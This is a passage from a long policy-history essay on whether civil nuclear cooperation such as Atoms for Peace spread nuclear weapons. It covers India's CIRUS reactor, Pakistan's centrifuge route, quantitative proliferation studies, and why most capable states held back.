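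Canada offered better terms. It agreed to supply and largely finance a 40-megawatt research reactor at Trombay, near Bombay, which became known as CIRUS. The reactor used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. This allowed it to run on natural uranium, which India had, so India would not depend on a foreign enrichment plant for fuel. The AEC sold India ten tons of heavy water. The Arms Control Association dates the sale to February 1955, but *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider 1974), an American diplomatic cable, dates the agreement to 1956.

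India promised Canada and the United States that it would use the CIRUS reactor only for peaceful purposes, but neither country secured the right to check. A Canadian official later explained, in a memo released by the National Security Archive, that negotiators had drawn up the 1956 agreement before anyone was emphasizing safeguards.

CIRUS started up in 1960 and was in regular operation by 1963. The quality of a reactor's plutonium depends on how long the fuel stays inside. In fuel left for a long time, other plutonium isotopes build up that can set off a bomb too early. A power station that removes its fuel quickly wastes money and looks suspicious. A research reactor sells no electricity, so the practice costs its operator less. Rajaraman (2008), in *Estimates of India's Fissile Material Stocks*, assumes that India ran CIRUS this way, and the yearly output follows from three figures:

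- Running all year at 40 megawatts, the reactor would produce 14,600 megawatt-days of heat.
- Each megawatt-day yields about 0.9 grams of weapons-grade plutonium, or roughly 13 kg a year.
- CIRUS actually ran at about 70 per cent of its capacity, which reduces the total to about 9 kg.

CIRUS made enough plutonium for about one bomb a year, by the IAEA's measure of 8 kg per bomb (a "significant quantity"). India still had to separate the plutonium from the spent fuel. From 1964, a plant at Trombay could reprocess 30 tons of fuel a year, while CIRUS discharged only about 10 tons a year by Rajaraman's figures.

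*Possibility of an Indian Nuclear Test*, a State Department intelligence assessment, estimated in February 1972 that India probably had 50 to 60 kg of separated plutonium, enough for six or seven bombs by the IAEA's measure (Cline, 1972). After India's test in 1974, Canadian officials put the stock at 50 to 100 kg, enough for 6 to 12 bombs, according to a cable from the American embassy in Ottawa (U.S. State Department, 1974). The cable described the figure as closer to a guess than an estimate, but even at the lower end, a single research reactor had given India enough plutonium for a small arsenal.

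Cline also noticed the gap in the agreements. They limited CIRUS to peaceful purposes but did not specifically rule out a "peaceful" nuclear explosion, which engineers then hoped to use for mining and excavation. In 1970 the United States told India that it would not accept any nuclear explosion as a peaceful use, because a peaceful explosive is indistinguishable from a bomb. Indian officials disagreed. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device under the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from CIRUS, and called the test peaceful. It surprised the United States. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) found that American intelligence had given the Indian programme a low priority.

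The amount of aid is a poor measure of its effect. The United States gave India more than $93 million in nuclear loans and grants between 1954 and 1974, and three-quarters of it went to a power station at Tarapur. That station ran on American enriched fuel, under inspection, and Cline judged its plutonium unsuitable for Indian weapons. India was a user at Tarapur, because it needed a supplier's cooperation, but a holder at CIRUS, where it had its own fuel and nobody inspected the reactor. Inspection may not explain the whole difference, however. Canadian inspectors knew that several fuel bundles had been removed unusually early from a safeguarded power station in Rajasthan, and they privately suspected that it had also contributed some plutonium.

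India also learned to build reactors itself. By 1972 it was building two more power reactors at Kalpakkam, without foreign help or safeguards, to essentially the same Canadian design as the Rajasthan station. Cline calculated that each could make about 160 kg of plutonium a year. India later built Dhruva, a larger plutonium-producing reactor next to CIRUS. When Canada stopped its supplies after the 1974 test, the Soviet Union supplied India instead. The test led exporting states to tighten their rules, but they could not take back the reactor or training India had already received.

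India might still have built a bomb without Atoms for Peace. It had capable scientists, its own uranium and, after China's first test in 1964, a nuclear-armed rival next door. But the Arms Control Association concludes that building one would have been much harder without the program, and the evidence from CIRUS supports that.

### Tehran's reactor and Pakistan's centrifuges

Iran signed a civil nuclear agreement with the United States in 1957. The Americans supplied a 5-megawatt research reactor, which started up in Tehran in 1967, and a few kilograms of highly enriched uranium to fuel it. The reactor was a poor source of plutonium. At the CIRUS rate, a reactor of that size running on natural uranium would make about 1.6 kg a year, and highly enriched fuel makes far less because it contains so little uranium-238. Iran accepted IAEA inspection after it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation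 Treaty in 1970. But in the years around 1990, Iranian scientists used the reactor for small plutonium experiments that they did not declare to the agency.

The small reactor in Tehran that the United States had given Iran came to matter mainly as a stated civil reason for enriching uranium, a much more dangerous activity. The United States cut off the reactor's fuel after the 1979 revolution, and Argentina later provided a replacement enriched to just under 20 per cent. When that ran low, Iran began enriching its own uranium to the same level in 2010, saying that the reactor needed it. Reaching that level takes most of the work needed to make weapons-grade uranium. Iran's centrifuges were based on a design from Pakistan and did not come from the United States.

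Pakistan had no nuclear programme before Atoms for Peace. The United States supplied a research reactor that started up in 1965, and Canada built a power station at Karachi, both under safeguards. Pakistani scientists trained abroad. One of them, Munir Ahmad Khan, studied at Argonne, worked for the IAEA and then ran Pakistan's atomic energy commission from 1972. Pakistan's leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, decided to pursue a weapon that year. France agreed to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant but backed out in 1978 under American pressure.

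By then Pakistan had another route. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in West Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium, took a job in 1972 with a Dutch engineering firm. The firm worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriched uranium for power stations. Khan copied Urenco's centrifuge designs, took them to Pakistan at the end of 1975 and bought many of the parts from European companies. Pakistan used the centrifuges to make the highly enriched uranium for its bombs, which it tested in 1998. Khan's network also sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

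Atoms for Peace helped Pakistan train scientists and build institutions, but A. Q. Khan took the technology for making bomb material from a Dutch civil company without its consent. NuclearPolicy101 lists Pakistan among the countries that benefited from the reprocessing knowledge shared at Geneva, but plutonium chemistry can't have contributed much to Pakistan's first bombs, which used uranium. Better security at the Dutch company might have stopped Khan, though stricter rules for American reactors would not have.

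### Secret help that was not civil sharing

Hymans (2023) uses "Atoms for Peace" for all civil nuclear cooperation that governments conducted openly, whichever country supplied it. This definition includes the Canadian-supplied CIRUS reactor but excludes Israel's reactor at Dimona. France secretly agreed in 1957 to help build the Dimona reactor and an underground plant for separating plutonium, and Israel once told American officials that the site was a textile factory. Norway sold Israel heavy water for the reactor in return for a promise of peaceful use. The United States had openly provided Israel with a small, inspected reactor at Soreq.

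Critics of Atoms for Peace often don't separate its effects from other sources of nuclear capability. Sokolski includes Dimona in a list of bomb programmes that grew out of "peaceful" reactors, and says that Britain, Russia and France also used civil power plants to make bombs. But Britain had tested its first bomb 14 months before Eisenhower's speech, and the Soviet Union more than four years before. The Arms Control Association names Israel among the countries that diverted American assistance to military use, but doesn't identify what Israel diverted. American training and published research may well have helped Israeli scientists, but the plutonium came from a plant France had secretly supplied.

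China received military help too. In 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to assist China's weapons programme and promised a sample bomb, but it withdrew before delivering one. China tested its own bomb in 1964. In these cases, the French and Soviet governments knowingly helped another country towards a weapon, and safeguards on civil trade would not have stopped them.

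## Did sharing civil nuclear technology produce more nuclear weapons?

India made its first bomb with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, so civil nuclear sharing contributed to at least one arsenal. Critics of Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme go much further. Henry Sokolski has written that without it the spread of nuclear weapons "would have been far more limited and would have come much later" (quoted in Hymans 2011, *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*). The histories of India and Pakistan can't show whether he is right, because they leave out the countries that received similar help and never built a bomb.

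Since 2009, several political scientists have tried to answer this question statistically. For each country in each year (a "country-year"), they record what nuclear help the country had received, how rich and how threatened it was, and whether it started a weapons programme ("pursuit") or obtained a bomb ("acquisition"). They then compare countries that had received help with similar countries that had not.

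There are good reasons to expect civil nuclear programmes to make weapons more likely. A civil programme trains engineers and produces plutonium. It also creates an organisation whose leaders may lobby for a bomb to get a bigger budget. A government with nuclear power stations has an innocent explanation for buying an enrichment or reprocessing plant.

### Agreements to cooperate

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, collected more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear agreements signed from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received civil help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to acquire a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the odds, and Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

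Fuhrmann's explanation is that having reactors and trained staff may tempt a government in a crisis to start a weapons programme it would never start from nothing. According to a summary of Fuhrmann's later book, posted by Marshal (2012), the risk rises most when the crisis comes after the aid. Pakistan fits this pattern well. It was already receiving foreign help with reactors when it lost a war with India in 1971, and it decided to pursue a weapon the following year.

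The IAEA also gives countries technical aid, including help with medicine, farming and the fuel cycle, the chain of work that runs from uranium mining to spent fuel. In 2014 Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that countries that received fuel-cycle aid were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons, as Miller notes in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). This finding is narrower than Fuhrmann's, since it covers only one kind of aid and much of the fuel cycle is close to bomb-making.

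The number of agreements a country signed is an imperfect measure of the help it received, because it also reflects the government's interest in nuclear technology. A government that wanted to keep the option of building a bomb had good reason to sign as many agreements as it could. Some agreements also led to very little. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never began building a power reactor.

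In a separate study of the same agreements, Fuhrmann found that suppliers favoured allies, fellow democracies and the enemies of their enemies. A country that shares an enemy with its supplier already has a reason to want a bomb, so some of the danger attributed to the aid may have existed before it. Countries with a nuclear-armed ally may have less need for a bomb because that ally may protect them. The choice of partners could therefore make aid look more or less dangerous than it was.

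### Enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and bomb designs

*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) looked only at the most dangerous kinds of help, which it called sensitive nuclear assistance. Help counted as sensitive if a supplier helped a country design or build nuclear weapons, gave it a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helped it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could make such material. Training, research reactors and power reactors did not count.

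Help of this kind can save a country years of failure. Between 1981 and 1991 Iraq tried several ways of enriching uranium, including centrifuges, and failed at most of them. Centrifuge rotors spin at about 300 metres per second, and inexperienced engineers struggle to stop them from crashing. Pakistan had an easier time with Chinese help. China gave it enrichment technology in the early 1980s, kept technicians there until the plant was fully running, and supplied highly enriched uranium and a bomb design. With French help, Israel went from one small research reactor in 1958 to its first bomb in 1967.

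Kroenig found twelve recipients between 1945 and 2000. Three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan), or 25 per cent, had the bomb by 2000, compared with about 4 per cent of the other countries in the data. North Korea, another recipient, tested its first bomb in 2006.

Kroenig used a hazard model, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the chance that a country without the bomb will get it at any given moment. After controlling for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, political system and trade, he found that sensitive help raised this chance by 711 per cent, or about eightfold. Among countries already trying to build a bomb, it raised the chance by 338 per cent, or a little more than fourfold. The smaller figure is probably the better estimate of the help's effect, because it compares recipients with other countries that also wanted a bomb.

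Recipients were unusual in other ways too, such as having a long-standing rival in about three-quarters of their country-years, compared with about a quarter for other countries. Kroenig therefore matched each aided country-year with the most similar unaided one and reran the analysis. The estimated increase in risk grew to more than 1,200 per cent.

These percentages are less precise than they look. Only nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and Kroenig's main model has nine explanatory variables. Its standard error implies that sensitive help might have multiplied the risk by as little as 2 or as much as 28. The direction of the result is more reliable, since it stayed the same when Kroenig removed China, Israel and Pakistan one at a time.

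A bigger problem for judging Atoms for Peace is that Kroenig counted military and civil assistance together. The Soviet Union and France knowingly gave military help to China and Israel respectively. Japan got reprocessing technology from France, and Brazil got reprocessing and enrichment technology from West Germany, but both transfers were part of civil programmes and neither recipient has built a bomb. Kroenig counted India as having received no sensitive help, because the CIRUS reactor was a research reactor.

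Kroenig also treats Egypt inconsistently. He presents it as a country that failed to get a bomb because suppliers kept turning it down, but his list of recipients includes Egypt, for French help with reprocessing from 1980. His main result, that countries that get help making bomb material are more likely to get a bomb, still makes sense. It is much weaker evidence about countries that received only reactors and training.

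### Power reactors

Miller asked whether countries that build nuclear power stations are more likely to seek the bomb. The study covers 1954, when the first power reactor started supplying electricity to a grid, to 2000. It ignores research reactors and agreements that led to no construction. The answer depends on whether reactors still under construction count:

| Country's situation that year | Chance of starting a weapons programme | Country-years |
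|---|---|---|
| No power reactor operating | 0.25% | 5,606 |
| Power reactor operating | 0.17% | 592 |
| None operating or under construction | 0.20% | 5,418 |
| One operating or under construction | 0.51% | 780 |

Countries with a working power reactor were slightly less likely than others to start a weapons programme. When reactors under construction are also counted, countries with an energy programme were about two and a half times as likely as others to start a weapons programme. That gap is suggestive at most, because one at least as large would appear about one time in ten if there were no real difference between the groups (p = 0.10).

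The percentages imply only 15 new weapons programmes in the whole period. One of these began in a country with a working power reactor, Argentina, and scholars disagree about whether Argentina ever meant to build a bomb. If one more country with a working reactor had started a weapons programme, the rate for such countries would have doubled to 0.34 per cent, which is higher than the rate for other countries. The larger gap in the table comes from four countries. Iran is one of them, although it had stopped work on its reactor at Bushehr by the time it started its weapons programme.

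Rich industrial countries can afford both power stations and bombs, so Miller adjusted for wealth and industrial capacity. The odds of starting a weapons programme were then 1.4 times as high in countries with an energy programme, but the difference was far from statistically significant. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by 7.24. In seven of Miller's nine versions of the test, energy programmes were associated with lower odds of pursuing weapons, but none of the nine results was statistically significant.

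Adjusting for industrial capacity may hide part of the effect, though, because the measure of capacity depends partly on how much electricity a country produces, including from nuclear power stations.

The histories of individual countries are also evidence against a simple path from nuclear power to nuclear weapons. Miller lists 28 countries that had energy programmes and never pursued weapons. Ten countries had an energy programme at some point while they were pursuing a bomb, but in five of them, including France, South Africa and South Korea, the weapons programme came first. Pakistan's first power reactor began operating eleven months after its weapons programme started.

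A nuclear energy programme might still help a country that has already decided to build a bomb. Nine of the countries that tried had an energy programme when their weapons effort ended, or have one now if the effort may be continuing. Four of the nine (44 per cent) succeeded: France, India, Pakistan and South Africa. Of the eight countries without an energy programme, three (37.5 per cent) succeeded: China, Israel and North Korea. The size of this gap depends on how North Korea is classified, because it briefly had power reactors under construction in the early 2000s as part of a deal with the United States. If it is counted as having an energy programme, the success rates become five out of ten (50 per cent) with a programme and two out of seven (29 per cent) without.

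Miller concludes that energy programmes have had a near-zero effect overall, which is a stronger claim than the data support. The data show no sign of the large effect many analysts expected, but 15 weapons programmes are too few to rule out a moderate one.

### How an energy programme can hold a government back

Miller accepts that a nuclear energy programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that it also makes building one politically harder. Other governments have worried since 1945 that energy programmes could lead to weapons, and have acted on that concern.

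A civil nuclear programme can restrain weapons work by attracting attention. A country that builds power stations buys equipment from foreign firms, usually admits inspectors, and has large buildings and well-known scientists for intelligence agencies to watch. A country that wants to build a bomb in secret may therefore do better without a civil programme. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and judged that Iraq's chances of a bomb by the 1990s depended critically on a foreign supplier providing a large reactor soon. Iraq was pursuing uranium enrichment instead, largely unnoticed, and was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the work.

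Miller tested this with 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were pursuing weapons. When a country had an energy programme, the agencies underestimated its weapons programme in 14.8 per cent of assessments and overestimated it in 48.1 per cent. When a country had no energy programme, they underestimated its weapons programme in 51.5 per cent and overestimated it in 15.2 per cent. They were right about a third of the time in both groups. So the evidence shows that energy programmes made American analysts more suspicious, but it is much less clear that the programmes made them better informed. Suspicion might be enough to bring pressure on a government, but governments that have made less progress than analysts fear also come under suspicion. The American government chose which assessments to release, which could also distort the figures.

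The other restraint is dependence on foreign fuel. Owners of power reactors usually import enriched fuel from one of a few major suppliers, as Harvard's Belfer Center points out. In 2017, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. A supplier can threaten to stop deliveries. Between 1945 and 2000, countries that were pursuing a bomb and had an energy programme faced American sanctions in 29 per cent of country-years, compared with 8.9 per cent for countries pursuing one without an energy programme.

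Sweden became dependent on American nuclear supplies without meaning to. It started its energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a bomb, with plutonium as a by-product of electricity. By the early 1960s its reactors used heavy water from the United States, and using them for weapons would have gone against the spirit of its agreement with Washington. Sweden would also have needed a reprocessing plant, which its small power industry could not justify economically until 1975. By 1963 Swedish officials had found that reactors running on American enriched fuel made more financial sense. The United States was keeping the price of that fuel low to encourage this choice. Those reactors produced plutonium less suited to weapons and were subject to American inspections.

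At a meeting in 1977, most Taiwanese officials said Taiwan had to accept American demands over its nuclear work, because nuclear power would soon produce half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Taiwan gave up its weapons programme in the late 1970s, and so did South Korea, which faced similar pressure from the United States and Canada. But the United States also threatened to withdraw its military protection from both, and nobody can say how much the fuel mattered by itself. Miller calls these easy cases for the theory, since all the countries involved were friendly with the United States.

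The restraint failed where the supplier had little leverage over the work needed to build a bomb. France chose a type of power reactor that made good weapons plutonium without outside supplies, and the United States did not threaten it with sanctions. South Africa used its energy programme to justify an enrichment plant, then made bomb material there. It faced sanctions, but its leaders believed these were also a response to apartheid and would continue even if they gave up the bomb. The United States waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan when it had other priorities.

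Miller's figures on assessments and sanctions cover only countries that were already pursuing a bomb, so they don't measure how many others decided against trying because they expected to be caught or cut off. A supplier's leverage also can't last if customers can buy elsewhere. By 2017 American firms had won only four export sales among the 60 reactors under construction worldwide, and Russia dominated the market. Russia takes back the spent fuel from reactors it supplies, as at Bushehr, but Miller thinks its export policy could become more permissive.

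### Scientists who leave and centrifuges built at home

Hymans argues that all these studies oversimplify by treating help as something a country just receives, when a government also needs scientists who will work for years on a secret project that other countries disapprove of. Hymans draws on the economist Albert Hirschman's observation that unhappy members of an organisation can leave, complain or stay loyal. Foreign training and contacts give scientists friends and job prospects abroad, which make it easier for them to leave or to argue with their own government.

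Hymans tested the effect of nuclear help by studying Yugoslavia, which received generous help from the United States, the Soviet Union and European countries when suppliers imposed few controls. If help always brought a bomb closer, it should have done so there. Instead, some Yugoslav scientists left, others challenged the government's plans, and the nuclear programme eventually collapsed. Suppliers also find it hard to pass on skills learned through hands-on work, so a recipient may own equipment it can't use well.

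Yugoslavia is only one country, and it may not have wanted a bomb very badly. The data Miller uses list it as having seriously considered nuclear weapons, but not as having taken major steps towards them. A scientist's career abroad can also help their home country build a bomb, as A. Q. Khan's helped Pakistan. Hymans does not deny such cases, and claims that open civil cooperation made some countries more able to build a bomb and others less able.

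Other countries may not have needed any help. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, examined the history of centrifuges in twenty countries. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that fourteen countries obtained centrifuges with very modest technical and human resources, and that, in Kemp's view, access to the technology stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. Kemp judges that nearly every state could now build the basic design, which dates from the 1960s, without foreign assistance or materials that exporters can control. According to MIT News, today's controls would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes.

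If Kemp is right, refusing to share civil technology can delay a determined government but probably can't stop it. Still, a country that can build a basic centrifuge may be far from able to run a plant full of them, as Iraq found. On Kemp's account, Pakistan, Iran, Libya and North Korea might have developed their own enrichment technology, but they all took or bought it from abroad, evidently because they thought the shortcut was worthwhile.

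### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement between Fuhrmann and Miller comes from a handful of countries that the two studies classify differently. Miller counts Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria as having pursued nuclear weapons without ever starting to build a power reactor. Fuhrmann's data records all five as having signed agreements about nuclear power. These countries, none of which got a bomb, can therefore support both the view that cooperation is associated with weapons programmes and the view that weapons programmes don't need power stations.

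The two findings can both be true. Miller suggests that the political restraints work mainly on large energy programmes, because a government loses far more when a supplier cuts off supplies to its electricity industry than when the supplier cancels an agreement that may have delivered little. A small research programme can provide knowledge and some equipment without creating much dependence. The contrast between Tarapur and CIRUS in India fits this explanation.

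Wanting a bomb may also lead countries to seek civil nuclear technology. Pakistan decided to seek a bomb in 1972 and began receiving French help with reprocessing in 1974. Taiwan and South Korea started weapons programmes shortly before they started power stations. In a study that only tested whether bombs and reactors are correlated, all three cases would count as evidence that civil technology leads to weapons. Miller tried to avoid this problem by comparing a country's reactors in one year with its decision on weapons in the next. This ensures that the reactors are measured before the decision, but it can't rule out that a government ordered them with a bomb already in mind.

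Researchers have also disagreed over which countries pursued a bomb and when. Philipp Bleek, using different dates, found no support for either Fuhrmann or Kroenig, and in some of his models civil aid was associated with fewer bombs. Bleek did not believe that aid could have prevented them and suspected that a missing variable explained the result. Alexander Montgomery got a similar result and took it more seriously. Hymans, who reports both, finds Montgomery's reading closer to his own view.

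With so few cases, it is easy to find patterns. Miller notes that researchers have identified more than thirty supposedly significant predictors of nuclear proliferation, about twice the number of new weapons programmes in Miller's own data. Mark Bell re-examined these predictors in 2016 and found that models built on some of the cases were generally poor at predicting the others. Kaplow (2024), in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation*, objects that most of this research assumes the causes of proliferation were the same in 2010 as in 1945, although nuclear technology has become easier to get and there are now international rules against spreading weapons. An average for the whole period may not describe either the 1950s or the present.

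### What each kind of help did

The evidence against sharing enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and bomb designs is strong. Kroenig's exact percentages deserve little trust, but the histories of China, Israel and Pakistan show in detail how this help led to weapons. When suppliers openly sold enrichment or reprocessing plants for civil use, the buyers usually gained the ability to make bomb material but did not build bombs. Miller counts 21 countries that developed such plants and never acquired nuclear weapons, 15 of which had nuclear energy programmes.

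Research reactors and training are harder to judge. Fuhrmann's results suggest they raised the risk on average, and CIRUS shows that one research reactor can be enough. But dozens of countries received reactors or training and did nothing military with them, and in Yugoslavia foreign ties may have hindered the weapons effort more than they helped it. A research reactor's danger depends on its size, its fuel and whether anyone inspects it, which a count of agreements doesn't show.

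Power reactors that run on imported fuel under inspection seem to be the safest of the major nuclear exports. No country has clearly gone from a working nuclear power station to a decision to build a bomb. That record is partly due to suppliers' precautions, so it doesn't justify supplying reactors without conditions. IAEA help with the fuel cycle deserves more caution than its help with medicine or farming, although a government that asks for fuel-cycle help may already be considering weapons, in which case the help did not prompt its interest.

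Sokolski's claim that the spread of nuclear weapons would have been "far more limited" without Atoms for Peace is overstated. Of the ten countries that have built nuclear weapons, civil sharing clearly helped India and trained scientists for Pakistan. But five of the other eight either had bombs before Eisenhower's speech or received help from suppliers who knew it was for military use. The claim that proliferation would have come later is more plausible, at least for India.

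Kemp's work also implies that far more countries could have built nuclear weapons than have. If most governments have for decades been able to build a basic centrifuge, many must have held back because they didn't want nuclear weapons or feared the consequences of trying to build them.

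## Why did most states that could build the bomb not do so?

In March 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that no country had yet "resisted the temptation" to make atomic weapons once it had the physical ability. By then the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had made them, and France had tested its first bomb just the month before. Canada was arguably already an exception, since it had worked on the wartime bomb project and had a large reactor but had built no weapon. Most experts still shared Healey's view. Carl Robichaud, a longtime funder of nuclear security work, cites in Asterisk a survey of classified and academic forecasts made between 1949 and 1964, the overwhelming majority of which treated the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries as inevitable.

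In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, had just given him a secret study naming eight countries that might get the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. McNamara expected many more to follow, because the cost might fall by a factor of two to five.

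Nine countries have nuclear weapons. South Africa built six and then dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory. Four of the eight countries on McNamara's list (China, Israel, India and South Africa) built a bomb, so the list was a fair guide to who was tempted, though it omitted Pakistan and North Korea. His bigger mistake was to expect many more countries to follow. The CIA made the same mistake after India's 1974 test, when it listed ten countries that might build nuclear weapons. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built them since.

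### How many countries came close

Fuhrmann and Tkach treat a country as able to build a bomb if it has had an enrichment or reprocessing plant. They count 31 such countries, ten of which acquired weapons. The 31 countries built 241 plants up to 2012, and in 1987, the peak year, 22 countries were running 99 of them. The number of countries with a plant barely changed after the early 1970s.

The count of 31 countries is generous, because a single laboratory is enough to put a country on the list, and two-fifths of the plants were only laboratory-sized. But in 22 of those countries at least one plant had some military purpose, and 21 countries built at least one in secret. Only ten built a weapon, so about a dozen governments began work with a military purpose and stopped before building one. A government that never wanted a bomb did not need restraining, so these dozen cases are the ones that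 most need explaining.

### A treaty that trades access for restraint

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, applies conditional sharing worldwide. A country without nuclear weapons promises not to get them and lets the IAEA inspect all its nuclear material. In return, it keeps the right to civil nuclear technology and can expect help with it. The five countries that tested a bomb before 1967 promise not to pass weapons on, and to negotiate towards disarmament "in good faith", with no deadline.

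Some states held back partly because inspections reassured them about their neighbours. A government that gives up the bomb takes a risk if its neighbour does not, and inspections give each some evidence of what the other is doing. Argentina and Brazil were rivals, and both built enrichment plants while refusing to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear sites, and both joined the treaty later that decade. The change from military to civilian government in both countries during the 1980s probably contributed too.

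The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, but that is weak evidence of how much restraint it caused. Robichaud compares the young treaty to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". The countries with the strongest interest in a bomb (Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa) all stayed out at first, and many of the early members had not been seeking one.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty also has a gap. In exchange for forgoing nuclear weapons, members may enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel for peaceful purposes, so a country can acquire most of what a bomb requires without breaking the treaty. Under a basic inspection agreement, the IAEA looks mainly at the sites and material the government has declared. In the 1990s the agency learned that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had run a hidden weapons programme. It responded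 with the Additional Protocol, a stricter agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. The protocol is voluntary, and about 140 countries have accepted it.

### Export rules after India's test

India had never joined the treaty, so its 1974 explosion broke none of the treaty's rules. But it showed exporting countries that a reactor sold on weak terms could help the buyer build a bomb. That year they agreed on a "trigger list" of nuclear goods, named because an order for any item on it triggers a demand for IAEA inspection. The main exporters also began meeting in London and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

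A common rule matters because a strict supplier acting alone mostly loses business to a laxer one. The United States lost a reactor sale this way when India rejected its terms and accepted Canada's. But the suppliers' guidelines are voluntary and depend on each government to enforce them on its own companies.

The United States went further by itself. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, a country without recognised nuclear-weapon status could buy American reactors or fuel only if it accepted inspection of all its nuclear work, including plants it had built without American help. The law also applied to existing customers. India refused the inspections, so the United States stopped supplying fuel to the power station at Tarapur. France took over in 1982 with American agreement. India kept its electricity and its uninspected plants, and the United States lost most of its influence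 over them. The demand became much more effective after the other main suppliers adopted it in 1992.

### What allies offered and threatened

A country that expects the United States to defend it has less reason to build its own bomb. The United States can also threaten to withdraw its protection if an ally tries to build one. An American strategist quoted in ChinaTalk's *will everyone get nukes* calls these security guarantees the best tool the United States has had against proliferation, and credits them with largely preventing the spread of nuclear weapons that Kennedy predicted.

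McNamara's list gives that claim some support. Three of the four countries on it that never built a bomb (Australia, Japan and West Germany) were American allies, while none of the four that built one had an American treaty guarantee. But Britain and France were both in NATO when they tested their first bombs, so a guarantee doesn't always stop a country from building one.

In 1971 the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions from South Korea. President Park Chung-hee, no longer sure of American protection, started a weapons programme and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials warned that the whole security relationship was at stake. Fear of losing the alliance did much to end the programme, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in early 1976.

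Taiwan gave up its first weapons effort in the late 1970s under the pressure on its fuel supply and security described earlier, but resumed sensitive work in the 1980s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official in the programme who had been informing the CIA, left for the United States. Washington then made Taiwan shut down its largest research reactor, which was supplied by Canada and closely resembled India's CIRUS. American pressure worked because the United States knew about the work and Taiwan had no other protector.

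Guarantees are hard to make believable. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026) explains that a war which threatens an ally's existence need not threaten the guarantor's. The United States is far from both its allies and their enemies, and could save its own cities by staying out. South Koreans seem to be aware of this, as more than 70 per cent supported a South Korean bomb in a February 2024 poll reported in CSIS's *Returning to an Era of Competition and Nuclear Risk*. President Lee Jae-myung says the country has no plans for one, and according to PIR Center's *Nuclear Newcomers Club* it has no enrichment or reprocessing plant. The pressure put on South Korea in the 1970s therefore still has an effect, even though confidence in the guarantee has faded, because the country would have to build such plants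 before it could make a bomb.

### Sweden's decision

Sweden, the fourth country on McNamara's list that held back, belonged to no alliance. Its military commanders called for nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and Prime Minister Tage Erlander was at first inclined to agree. But the governing Social Democrats were divided, and the party's women's federation campaigned against a bomb. Erlander postponed the decision, which held the party together and let scientists continue research under the label of protection against nuclear attack.

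The delay made a Swedish bomb less likely. Officers began to see that a bomb programme would take money from aircraft and other conventional forces. Many Swedish planners also assumed that the United States would help in a war with the Soviet Union, even without a defence treaty. Cheap American fuel had also drawn the civil programme away from the reactors best suited to making weapons. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

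Nobody forced Sweden to stop pursuing the bomb, but American nuclear fuel and the hope of American help made restraint easier. Robichaud thinks the most important restraint may be a norm, a widespread belief among governments that nuclear weapons are neither useful nor respectable. That may be right, but the norm's effect is hard to separate from the effects of cost and need, because a government that finds the bomb distasteful, expensive and unnecessary will give whichever reason sounds best.

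### Where the restraints failed

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted regular inspections, but it hid its enrichment work by not telling inspectors where to look. It pursued this work in the 1980s, partly at a site they were inspecting. Outsiders discovered how far it had got only after the 1991 Gulf War gave inspectors the power to go where they wanted.

In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples. When they asked for special inspections, the government announced that it would leave the treaty. William Perry, then the American defence secretary, later said that his government had been "prepared to risk a war to stop it". A 1994 deal, the Agreed Framework, froze the plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and new reactors, but it collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty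 permits withdrawal on three months' notice, and North Korea already traded so little that sanctions were not much of a threat.

Pakistan never joined the treaty, and the A. Q. Khan network evaded the export rules, which applied only to governments in the suppliers' club. Still, the network spread latency more than bombs. Libya handed over its equipment from 2003, Iran has not built a weapon, and North Korea made its first bombs from plutonium, which Khan did not sell. Governments have also given secret help. New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents* lists several cases, including the plutonium-producing reactor North Korea built for Syria.

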